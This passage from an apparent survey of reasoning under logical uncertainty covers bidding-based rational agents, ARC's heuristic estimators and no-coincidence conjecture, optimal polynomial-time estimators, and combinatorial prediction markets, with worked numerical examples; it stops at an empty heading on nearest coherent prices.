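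The promises are necessary because the agent may test different hypotheses on different problems. Suppose it chooses between amounts of money, alternating between poor rounds, which offer 0.2 or 0.4, and rich rounds, which offer 0.6 or 0.9. One hypothesis always recommends the larger amount, but the agent happens to test it only in poor rounds, where it earns 0.4. Another recommends the smaller amount, and the agent tests it only in rich rounds, where it earns 0.6. Comparing average rewards would favour the second hypothesis, even though its advice is worse. But the first hypothesis can promise 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones. The reward matches the promise in every test, so the agent can't keep estimating less than 0.9 in rich rounds.

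### A sure 0.6 or a digit of pi

Oesterheld and colleagues consider a choice between a sure 0.6 and an option that pays the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. As with Savage's bet, standard decision theory requires computing the digit, but a sensible person who can't compute it takes the 0.6.

Suppose the agent faces this choice in every round, each time with a more remote digit, and no efficient program can predict the digits better than a coin toss. One hypothesis always recommends the sure option and promises 0.6. Its record stays at 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.6. Since the agent must not overestimate, its average reward must reach 0.6 in the long run. If it bets on the digit in a fraction f of the rounds, it earns 0.6 − 0.1f on average, so f must tend to 0.

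Another hypothesis might recommend the digit and promise 0.7. The agent must keep testing it, but each test lowers its record by 0.2 on average, so the agent is justified in rejecting it. If the sure option gave a reward of only 0.4, hypotheses that recommend the digit and promise 0.49 or 0.499 would build good records, and the agent would have to bet on the digit in nearly every round.

If a fast rule for predicting the digits did exist, a hypothesis could use it to recommend taking the digit when it is 1 and the sure 0.6 when it is 0. The promised rewards of 1 and 0.6 would always match the actual rewards, and the agent would have to earn about 0.8 on average.

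### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by giving each hypothesis an account of virtual money and holding an auction in every round. A hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and announces the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance in each round, for example 1/(n·i²) in round n for the ith hypothesis on the list.

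Suppose hypothesis S recommends the sure option and promises 0.6, and hypothesis D recommends the digit and promises 0.7. At some point S has 1 and D has 0.9. D wins with a bid of 0.7, the digit is a 1, and D's money rises to 1.2. D wins again with the same bid, the digit is a 0, and D is left with 0.5. D can now bid only 0.5, so S wins, pays 0.6 and receives 0.6. S keeps winning without gain or loss until the allowances raise D's money above 0.6.

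D's bets become rare. If D is second on the list, its allowances over the first million rounds total less than 4. It has to pay more than 0.6 for a digit worth 0.5, so on average it loses more than 0.1 per bet and can afford fewer than 40 bets.

The auction meets the condition on overestimation because no hypothesis can go into debt. The money in all the accounts equals the allowances plus the rewards minus the winning bids, and the winning bids are the agent's estimates. The estimates can therefore exceed the rewards by no more than the total allowances. With the allowances above, this total is about 12 after 1,000 rounds, which limits the average overestimation per round to about 0.012. After a million rounds the total is about 24, and the limit falls to about 0.000024.

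It also gives every hypothesis enough tests. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so one that never won again would eventually have more than 1 and could bid its full promise. If it then promised more than the agent's estimate, it would outbid the winner, contradicting the assumption that it never wins again. A hypothesis that the agent rejects infinitely often must therefore win infinitely often. Whenever the agent rejects it, it has less money than it promises, and so less than 1. Since its total allowance grows without limit, it must have lost the rest in tests, so its record falls towards minus infinity.

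The auction needs much less computation than the logical induction algorithm, because it only has to find the highest bid instead of searching for prices that no trader can exploit. If each hypothesis takes on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs on the order of g(t)·q(t), where q must grow without limit but can do so as slowly as the designer likes. If in infinitely many rounds the agent has at least two options and estimates its reward at less than 1, g(t) steps alone are not enough. Some hypothesis could then run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent doesn't choose, and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

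### What the agent earns

Suppose that in each round an efficient program can identify an option and a guaranteed minimum reward L_t for it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the agent's average reward is at least the average of L_t. The argument is the same as for the sure 0.6, since the option's reward is never less than the L_t that a hypothesis promises. So if the agent can always decline bets at no cost, it can't keep losing money to someone who offers it bad ones. In the paradox above, it learns to take the sure 0.5 in almost every round.

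A similar theorem covers options with pseudorandom payoffs, which bets on remote digits of pi seem to have. In the long run, the agent earns at least the mean payoff of these options. The payoffs must look random even when checked by rules with as much computing time as the agent, because the agent chooses when to test a hypothesis. If its auction happened to test bets on a digit only when the digit was 0, the agent would reject a sound hypothesis.

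The agent also does well when its environment predicts its choices. Suppose the agent takes option 1 with probability p, option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 0.75, and one that always takes option 2 earns 0.25. The auction is deterministic, so p is 0 or 1 in each round. Whenever the agent follows a hypothesis that recommends option 1 and promises 0.75, it therefore earns 0.75, so it learns to take option 1.

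Researchers who study learning from repeated choices often require an agent to minimize regret, the gap between the best option's reward and the reward the agent gets. In this example, the expected regret is p²/4, which is smallest at p = 0, where the agent gets the least reward. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues show that reinforcement learners that choose by estimated values can settle on a policy only if its actions are the best ones given that policy. Always taking option 1 fails this test, since option 2 would then give 0.25 more reward. Philosophers who think a rational agent should take the extra 0.25 will see the auction's choice as a mistake, and Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the question is controversial.

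### Games between two such agents

When two BRIAs play a game repeatedly, each earns at least its maximin payoff on average in the long run. The maximin payoff is the most a player can guarantee with a single fixed move, whatever the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players get 0.7 if they cooperate and 0.3 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other gets 0. The maximin payoff is then 0.3, which a player can guarantee by defecting.

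Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of BRIAs comes arbitrarily close to it. For example, two agents might always estimate 0.5 and cooperate in 96% of rounds. In the other 4%, one of them tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5, while the other defects, which is the worst move for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 then earns only 0.3 in each test, so its record falls far short of its promise. Both agents earn about 0.69 on average, which is more than they estimate, and the criterion allows this because it forbids only overestimation.

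This cooperation depends on how the pair arranges its tests, not on concern about later rounds, since each agent aims only at its present reward. If an agent tested defection in an ordinary round, it would earn 1, and the hypothesis would gain money. The theorem also covers pairs that defect in 99% of rounds and cooperate in 1%, because each player then averages 0.304. The criterion thus allows cooperation but doesn't predict it. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this possibility of cooperation with learning by regret.

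### The price of weaker demands

Unlike a logical inductor, a BRIA outputs only one number per round, for the option it takes. An observer could offer it a choice between the digit and various sure amounts and see at which amount it switches, but the BRIA itself doesn't assign probabilities to statements, so it has none that could be coherent or incoherent. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also imply coherence properties like those of logical inductors.

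The agent also learns less from each round than a logical inductor, which sees every proved statement, whatever its traders bet on. A BRIA sees only the reward of the option it chooses, so it loses 0.1 on average each time it tests the digit instead of taking a sure 0.6. It could lose far more by testing an option that gives no reward and also breaks its equipment, so that every later reward is 0. If a hypothesis keeps promising a reward of 1 for this option, the agent will eventually try it. Garrabrant's worry about disastrous random actions therefore applies to deliberate tests too.

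Like those of logical induction, the guarantees hold only in the limit, and they can take very long to have an effect. Suppose a hypothesis early on the list has accumulated wealth by recommending the digit and promising 0.49, while the hypothesis that recommends the sure 0.6 is tenth on the list and has never won. The tenth hypothesis must accumulate more than 0.49 to win, which takes more than 10^21 rounds with allowances of 1/(n·i²). Allowances of 1/(√n·i²) also satisfy the theory's conditions and would reduce the wait to less than 1,000 rounds, but they would raise the bound on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds from 0.012 to about 0.10.

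### Plans that take several steps

Under the theory, the agent is supposed to maximize only its present reward. If one option gives a reward of 0.6, and another gives 0.5 but adds 0.3 to the agent's reward in the next round, a BRIA learns to choose the first option.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes an auction that can reward such investments. The auction belongs to an older family of learning systems, including Baum's Hayek machine, in which simple programs buy and sell the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner. A program that takes the reward of 0.5 can therefore sell control of the improved situation for up to 0.3 more, and earn more than one that takes the reward of 0.6. The paper argues that, in equilibrium, each program has an incentive to bid the total future reward it expects. This argument applies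 to a market that has already settled, whereas the theorems about BRIAs cover what an agent learns from any starting point.

Selling control at every step can also penalize a good plan. Suppose a program pays 0.5 for a position that will be worth 0.9 or 0.1, depending on a coin toss. If it turns out to be worth 0.9, a rival bids 0.55 and takes over. Otherwise, the program keeps the position and collects 0.1. It receives 0.325 on average after paying 0.5, so it soon runs out of money even though its original bid was exactly right. It could protect itself by raising its bid to 0.9 after a good toss, but then it would have to revalue its position after every event.

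## Estimates from incomplete arguments

Logical inductors and bidding agents learn from long runs of similar questions. Mathematicians can often estimate a single quantity by reasoning from its definition, without such a record. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* whether an algorithm could do the same. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use such estimates to predict how neural networks behave.

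Someone who knows P(A) and P(B), but nothing about how A and B are related, estimates the probability of both as P(A)·P(B). If she later notices a connection, she revises the estimate. Christiano and his co-authors start from this default guess, which they call the presumption of independence. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in nearly the same form in 2012.

### Twin primes below one million

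Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but the presumption of independence lets us estimate how many pairs lie below one million. A number near x is prime with probability roughly 1/ln x. If the primality of x and of x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln x)². Integrating this from 2 to one million gives about 6,247 pairs. The cruder formula N/(ln N)², which treats every number as if it were close to a million, gives 5,239.

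Whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. For two unrelated numbers, neither is a multiple of 3 in 4/9 of cases. For x and x + 2, this happens only when x leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which is 1/3 of cases. The estimate is therefore multiplied by 3/4. For any odd prime p, the corresponding factor is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)².

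| Connection taken into account | Factor | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | about 0.966 | 8,248 |

The true count is 8,169, so the last estimate is about 1% too high. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured that no further correction matters in the long run. The first correction, though valid, more than doubled the error.

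Christiano and colleagues distinguish between estimates that are wrong by chance and those that are wrong because they overlook a connection. If twin primes were scattered at random with this density, the count would typically differ from 8,248 by about 90, so a gap of 79 is unremarkable. The estimated probabilities don't allow for overlooked connections. For example, the same method predicts 6,247 pairs of primes that differ by 1, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

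Some connections are much harder to notice. Under the presumption of independence, we would expect the equation a³ + b³ = c³ to have about three solutions in positive whole numbers with a and b up to a million, and infinitely many overall. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. It finds none because every large solution can be derived from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and noticing this changes the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

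The method did better on a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation has no solutions in positive integers, but the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, spaced very far apart. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

### What an estimator should satisfy

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns an estimate Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). It resembles a proof checker, except that it always gives an answer and has to combine arguments that point in different directions. It doesn't search for arguments of its own. They want it to have six properties, two of which they can state only informally:

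- **Constants.** The estimate of a fixed number c is c.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs.** Given a proof that X is at least 0, someone can construct an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- **Irrelevant arguments** (informal). An argument with no bearing on X doesn't change its estimate.
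- **Order and repetition.** Rearranging or repeating arguments changes nothing.
- **Presumption of independence** (informal). If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

They know of no estimator with all six properties. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint estimator then gives 1/2 for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products is 1 and the rest are 0, so the products add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

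Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, works through a calculation one step at a time, keeping track of means and correlations. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the factors of (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) have means 0 and 1. Presuming the factors are independent gives an estimate of 0 for the mean of their product. But both contain z₂, so their covariance is 1, and adding this gives the correct mean of 1. Tracking every correlation in a large calculation would take too long, so the method tracks only those specified in the arguments and sets the rest to zero.

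Setting them to zero can conflict with respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

$$6-3.6-3.6+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=-1.2+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z).$$

If no argument mentions X and Z together, the method estimates this average as −1.2. A square is never negative, so no probability distribution fits these estimates. Raising this estimate to 0 would make it consistent with the proof but break linearity, because the estimates of the separate terms would still add up to −1.2.

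A better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average 0.42. This fix works for correlations between pairs of variables. When the missing information involves three or more variables at once, Christiano and colleagues know of no fix that avoids an exponential increase in computing time.

### Selected arguments

Valid arguments can mislead even an ideal estimator. Suppose a sum has thirty terms, ten equal to 2 and twenty equal to −1, so the total is 0. The estimator gives each term it hasn't calculated an expected value of 0. If someone shows it calculations of only the ten positive terms, its estimate of the total rises to 20.

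A debate doesn't reliably solve the problem. If a second person reveals a negative term after each positive one, the estimate after ten rounds is still 10, because a positive term counts for twice as much as a negative one. It returns to 0 only when the second person reveals the other ten negative terms. Christiano and colleagues describe infinite sums of this kind, with shrinking weights on later terms, where the estimate grows towards infinity during such a debate even though the sum is finite. Provable bounds don't guarantee convergence either. In another of their examples, the quantity provably lies between −1 and 1, but selected arguments can make the estimate swing forever between values near −1 and values near 1.

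The manipulator in Demski's theorem also showed the reasoner only true statements. To resist such selection, an estimator would need beliefs about how someone chose the arguments, which this framework leaves out. Christiano and colleagues think the problem may affect only badly behaved quantities. They expect that someone could write an argument about the number of twin primes so complete that no later argument would change the estimate much, since any large change would be a major discovery in number theory. They propose testing estimators on many such examples.

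### Unpredictable errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Before any digit is calculated, the estimator assigns each one 4.5, the average of the digits 0 to 9, so its estimate of the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true value, 78. Before the first proof is given, the estimator's prediction of its next estimate should be 90.

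Writing G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, the requirement is

$$G\bigl(G(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\bigr)=G(Y\mid\Pi')\qquad\text{whenever }\Pi'\subseteq\Pi.$$

A logical inductor satisfies a similar condition on its future prices, but only in the limit. A second requirement, error orthogonality, is that the estimator should expect no correlation between its error on Y and its estimate of any other quantity X based on the same arguments or a subset of them. If it expected a correlation, it could improve its estimate of Y by adding a multiple of its estimate of X.

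A programmer could meet the first requirement by cheating. The program could recognize questions about its own later estimates and simply return its present one. Both requirements also involve the estimator's own code, so they provide little help in choosing an estimator in the first place. The 2024 paper therefore also tries an objective version, which it calls accuracy. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

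$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(Y))\,X\bigr]=0,$$

where the average is over a specified distribution of problems Y. This holds exactly when adding a multiple of X to f can't reduce its mean squared error. Linear regression produces an estimator that is accurate with respect to any given list of predictors.

But calculating the regression can be intractable, even with two predictors. Christiano and colleagues consider the average product of many correlated normal variables, which is a sum of exponentially many terms. Each argument adds up some of these terms, and combining two arguments by regression requires knowing how many terms they share. They prove that finding this number is as hard as counting the solutions of a satisfiability problem. Random sampling gives an approximate answer in reasonable time unless the arguments overlap too much.

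A regression that is accurate on average can also give absurd estimates. The permanent of a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. One estimate multiplies the two row sums and halves the result, a second does the same with the columns, and a third squares the sum of all entries and divides by 8. For entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, the regression is the row estimate plus the column estimate, minus the third estimate, plus 1/2. For the table with rows (3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), the permanent is 0.31, and the row and column estimates are both exactly right. The regression gives −0.24, even though a table of positive entries must have a positive permanent. Christiano and colleagues found similar failures in larger tables and concluded that accuracy is unlikely to be the right way to formalize the principle.

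### The no-coincidence conjecture

The project assumes that striking mathematical patterns have explanations that an estimator could use. In 2023 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed, as an informal principle, that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that, up to almost any limit, more primes leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4. Mathematicians now have a heuristic explanation for this pattern, but the only known proof depends on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

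In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* stated a precise version of the principle for reversible circuits, which map different 3n-bit inputs to different 3n-bit outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 5, 1,024 inputs end in five zeros. In a random circuit, each has about a 1 in 32 chance of producing an output that also ends in five zeros. About 32 of them should do so, and the chance that none do is less than 1 in 10 trillion.

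The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, and meets two conditions. For every circuit with the coincidence, the program accepts some explanation of polynomial length. For 99% of random circuits, it accepts no explanation. The program may wrongly accept a few circuits that lack the coincidence, so an explanation need not be a proof. The conjecture would be true if every circuit with the coincidence had a short proof of it, but few computer scientists expect all of them to have one.

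Some coincidences need no reason beyond chance. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, gives the example of the roughly 1,000 patterns that take 10 bits to specify. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten should occur by luck. He intends the principle to cover only coincidences too unlikely for the number of possible patterns to explain. He also says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the circuit property turned out to be common among random circuits.

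Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, with an extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger ones. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes replacing the circuits with random neural networks. A coincidence across many inputs is surprising only if the network's outputs on them are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that very wide random networks have this property exactly when the function applied at each unit is nonlinear and averages zero on standard normal inputs. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, averages about 0.4, so it qualifies only after that constant is subtracted.

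### Estimating neural networks without running them

People usually predict what a neural network will do by running it on random inputs, which works badly for rare failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains that the group made outperforming this method its main goal in 2025. *Low probability estimation* summarizes the group's matching sampling principle, the conjecture that an algorithm that uses the network's structure can do at least as well as random sampling on anything that sampling can estimate.

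The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for estimating probabilities in wide, untrained multilayer perceptrons (simple networks in which each layer feeds the next) with random weights. With about as much computation as N random samples need, the method sometimes estimates probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with a relative error below 30%. If N is one million, such a probability is 1 in 100 million. A set of one million samples would contain no such event 99% of the time, and the estimate would then be 0. The researchers also used their estimates to train one network to imitate another, but this didn't outperform ordinary training.

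*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder next step. Training creates structure that the presumption of independence would miss, and it is difficult to find arguments that describe this structure even in tiny networks. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC says that merely matching sampling would be "a major research breakthrough" for most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters.

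### The best efficient estimate on average

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, a paper whose later version Alexander Appel co-wrote, judges an estimator by its results instead of by how it handles arguments. A problem consists of a function f and a probability distribution over its inputs for each problem size. A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if, for every polynomial-time competitor Q,

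$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(x)-f(x))^2\bigr]\le\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\bigr]+\varepsilon,$$

where ε becomes negligible as the problems grow. If f is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, the two averages are expected Brier scores.

Suppose someone multiplies two large random primes, shows an estimator the product, and asks whether the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. If no efficient method can predict the answer, an optimal estimator gives "yes" a probability of about 50%. If the question is instead whether exactly one of the two primes leaves a remainder of 3, the answer is yes precisely when the product leaves a remainder of 3, so an optimal estimator has to give a probability close to 0 or 1.

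An optimal estimator may not exist, because a little more computing time might always allow a better one. But since squared error lies between 0 and 1, it can improve by 0.1 at most ten times, so large improvements must be rare as the time limit grows. Kosoy's existence theorems use this fact, and in them the gap ε vanishes only in an averaged sense. In one theorem, the estimator may use a short hint that depends on the problem's size but not on the particular input. In another, it needs no hint if a program can efficiently generate problems together with their answers, for example by choosing the two primes before multiplying them. The estimator can then try many short programs on solved examples and keep the best.

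Any two optimal estimators P and Q are close on average, though they may disagree completely on rare inputs. Their mean, (P + Q)/2, is also an efficient estimator, and its expected squared error is the average of theirs minus E[(P − Q)²]/4. Because P and Q are optimal, this error can be at most ε lower than either of theirs, so E[(P − Q)²] is at most 4ε.

Optimal estimators also approximately obey the rules of probability. If P is an optimal estimator of f, and S is an efficiently computable quantity between −1 and 1, the average of (P − f)·S must be close to 0, because otherwise adding a multiple of S to P would reduce the error. Choosing S to be 1 on some easily recognized class of inputs and 0 elsewhere shows that P is nearly right on average over that class, provided the class isn't too rare. For the same reason, P is approximately calibrated. The sum of optimal estimators for two quantities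 is optimal for their sum, so if A and B are mutually exclusive, the estimate for "A or B" nearly equals the sum of their estimates. If A implies B, the amount by which A's estimate exceeds B's is close to 0 on average. Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for A gives the conditional probability of B given A, as long as A isn't too rare.

This is a guarantee about correctness, which the presumption of independence lacks, but it doesn't apply to a single question such as the number of twin primes below one million. A very short program can print 8,169, and no estimator can do better by Kosoy's standard. Christiano and colleagues want reasonable answers to such questions, but their framework guarantees that an answer is accurate only as far as someone supplies proofs.

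An optimal estimate can be far from the truth in individual cases, even on a long series of questions. If a tenth of the digits far along in pi are 7s and no efficient method can predict which, the optimal estimate for "this digit is a 7" is about 10%, which is off by about 90 percentage points whenever the digit is a 7.

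## Prediction markets on logically related events

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell shares in future events, and the price serves as a forecast. Many of these events are logically related, so their prices can be inconsistent. Either the market's software or the traders must do the computation needed to remove the inconsistencies.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a market maker for logically related events in 2003. Unlike the market maker in logical induction, it calculates prices from a formula rather than by search, and it accepts a limited loss, which in effect pays traders for their information.

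### Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule

Suppose exactly one of several outcomes will happen, and traders hold q_i shares in outcome i. The rule is based on the cost function

$$C(q)=b\,\ln\sum_i e^{q_i/b}$$

where b is a positive constant. A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price per share for a very small purchase is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}.$$

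These prices are positive and add up to 1. A claim that covers several outcomes costs the sum of their prices, so the prices of all claims are coherent.

In a market with two outcomes, "yes" and "no", and b = 100, the cost function before any trades is 100 ln 2, about 69.31, and both prices are 0.50. A trader who buys 50 shares in "yes" raises the cost function to about 97.41, so she pays 28.09, and the price of "yes" moves to 0.62. If the answer is yes, she collects 50, for a gain of 21.91; otherwise she loses the 28.09 she paid.

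Her gain is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the new price to the old price for the outcome that happens. She maximizes her expected profit from this trade by buying until the price equals her own probability. But she might trade dishonestly now to profit from a later trade. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) cites a result that honest trading is an equilibrium even for traders who plan ahead, provided their private information is independent given the true outcome.

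The formula also limits the market maker's loss. When one trader follows another, their price ratios multiply, so the traders' total gain depends only on the first and last prices of the outcome that happened. The last price can't exceed 1, so they can gain at most 100 ln 2, or about 69.3, in total. A single trader who bought 500 shares in "yes" at the start would push its price above 0.99 and gain 68.6 if she was right. With a larger b, prices move less with each trade, but the maximum loss rises in proportion. For n outcomes that start at equal prices, the maximum loss is b ln n.

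### Too many joint outcomes

A race with ten horses can end in 3.6 million different orders, and one with twenty in more than 10^18. If either party can win each of fifty American states, there are 2^50 joint results. The market maker's maximum loss grows slowly with the number of outcomes. With b = 100, it is about 3,466 for the fifty states together, the same as for fifty separate markets. But the price formula sums a term for every joint outcome, so calculating it directly soon takes too long.

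Chen and colleagues prove that computing exact prices is #P-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists believe no such method exists, since counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one, and probably much harder. The result holds even if traders may bet only that a given horse finishes in a given position, only that one horse beats another, or only that at least one of two events happens. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the result to other pricing formulas that meet certain conditions.

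A trader can use prices to count the outcomes that satisfy a set of claims. For example, in a market on three events A, B and C, with b = 100, a trader buys 100 ln 8 shares, about 208, in "A or B", and the same number in "C or not B". Each purchase multiplies an outcome's term in the cost function's sum by 8 if the claim is true in that outcome. An outcome that satisfies both claims then contributes 64 to the sum, and any other outcome contributes at most 8. The trader pays about 358.35 in total, from which she can calculate that the sum is 288. Dividing by 64 gives 4.5, and rounding down gives 4, the number of outcomes that satisfy both claims. With enough events and claims, a trader could use the same kind of purchases to solve counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

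For bets on horses' finishing positions, coherent prices are easier to find than Hanson's particular prices. Chen and colleagues suggest instead keeping a table of prices with a row for each horse and a column for each position. After each trade, the market maker adjusts the affected entries, then rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. Garrett Birkhoff proved that any such table matches some probability distribution over the finishing orders, so the prices are coherent. The table has only 400 entries for twenty horses, and the market maker's loss still has a limit.

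Another option is to estimate the sums from random samples. Yahoo did this in Predictalot, a play-money market on the 2010 American college basketball tournament. It used one sample for the price it quoted and another for the price it charged, so that nobody could exploit the sampling errors. Some traders therefore paid prices quite different from the quoted ones.

### Separate prices, then repairs

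Most prediction markets do not account for logical connections between events. In 2012, the Irish exchange Intrade offered shares in Mitt Romney winning the Iowa primary and shares in his winning the first five primaries, including Iowa. It ran the two markets independently, so the five-primary share could cost more than the Iowa share, even though Romney could not win all five without winning Iowa.

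Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock (2012), in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*, describe a compromise in which the market maker applies Hanson's rule separately to small groups of claims. One group contains the two possible winners of a state, and another contains the four possible results in a pair of states. The market maker adds a group for a more complicated claim only when a trader asks for that claim, so the number of groups grows with the number of trades rather than the number of possible claims.

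The program then looks for contradictions between the groups. It has a set of constraints that any coherent prices satisfy. For example, the prices of "A and B" and "A and not B" must add up to the price of A. When prices violate a constraint, someone could make a sure profit, so the market maker takes this profit itself by trading until the constraint holds. There can be exponentially many constraints, so the program searches for badly violated ones instead of listing them all, a technique called constraint generation.

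Suppose two separate markets with b = 100 price both A and "not A" at 0.6. If the market maker moves both prices to 0.5, it gains 22.31 in one market and loses 18.23 in the other, whichever claim is true. This guaranteed profit of 4.08 reduces its maximum loss to traders. Arbitrage profit is limited even without a cap on stakes, because each trade moves the price against the trader.

Dudík and colleagues tested the method on more than 300,000 probability estimates that 16,000 people had given before the 2008 American presidential election. They treated each estimate as a trader with a fixed budget, who bought shares until the price matched the estimate or the money ran out. Ten states have only 1,024 possible joint results, so for ten states they could also compute Hanson's exact prices. Their market maker predicted better than independent markets except when the traders' budgets were very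 small. It did better than the exact prices on the Brier score and nearly as well on a logarithmic score.

An approximation could beat exact prices here because each trader acted only once. Under the exact rule, a trader with a large budget and a bad estimate could push a price close to 0 or 1, where it stayed until a later trader corrected it. In the new market, the prices of related claims pulled it back at once. The exact calculation could handle only about twenty states, while the new method could handle all fifty. Its designers also used it in public for the 2012 elections. Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues report in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections* that users could put together any of millions of predictions.

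### When every pair fits but the whole does not

Repairs of this kind can leave contradictions behind. Suppose a parliament will vote on three bills, and a market gives each a 50% chance of passing and sets a price of 0 on the claim that any given two will have the same outcome. The prices for each pair are consistent on their own, since a coin toss could decide which of the two bills passes. But each bill can only pass or fail, so at least two of the three must have the same outcome. A bettor can therefore get a third of a share in each of the three "same outcome" claims for free and collect at least 1/3.

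The prices are coherent for each pair of bills but incoherent as a whole. Dudík and colleagues' program can detect this if someone has asked for a price on "at least one bill passes". One of their inequalities requires that price to be at least the sum of the three bills' prices minus the sum of the prices for each pair of bills both passing. Here that minimum is 1.5, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

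Computer scientists have studied increasingly strict tests for such cases, including the Sherali–Adams hierarchy. Prices pass level k if every group of k statements can be given a probability distribution that matches the prices, with any two distributions agreeing on the statements they share. The prices for the bills pass level 2 but fail level 3. For fifty states, level 2 involves 4,900 probabilities and level 3 involves 156,800, which a computer can easily handle. The number grows quickly with the level, and only level 50 rules out every contradiction.

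Boaz Barak and David Steurer work with a different kind of test, based on squares. To apply it to the bills, let x, y and z each be 1 if the corresponding bill passes and −1 if it fails. A pseudodistribution of degree 2 assigns an average to each variable and each product of two variables. The averages must add up as ordinary averages do, and the square of any sum of multiples of the variables and a constant must never have a negative average. The prices above give each of the products xy, xz and yz an average of −1, because no two bills share a fate. The average of (x + y + z)² is then

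$$3+2(-1-1-1)=-3,$$

so the test rejects these prices although it looks only at pairs. Cumulant propagation, the estimation method that gave (X − 2Y + Z)² an average of −1.2, fails it for the same reason.

The test still accepts some incoherent prices. If each "same fate" claim costs 1/4, each product has an average of −1/2, and the average of the square is exactly 0. A bettor who buys a third of a share in each claim pays 1/4 and collects at least 1/3, for a sure profit of 1/12. Pseudodistributions of higher degree also cover products of more variables and exclude more contradictions. A computer can search for one of any fixed degree in polynomial time. Barak and Steurer suggest thinking of the numbers as the beliefs of an observer with limited computing power, who may not be able to detect that no actual distribution fits them.

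### Searching for the nearest coherent prices

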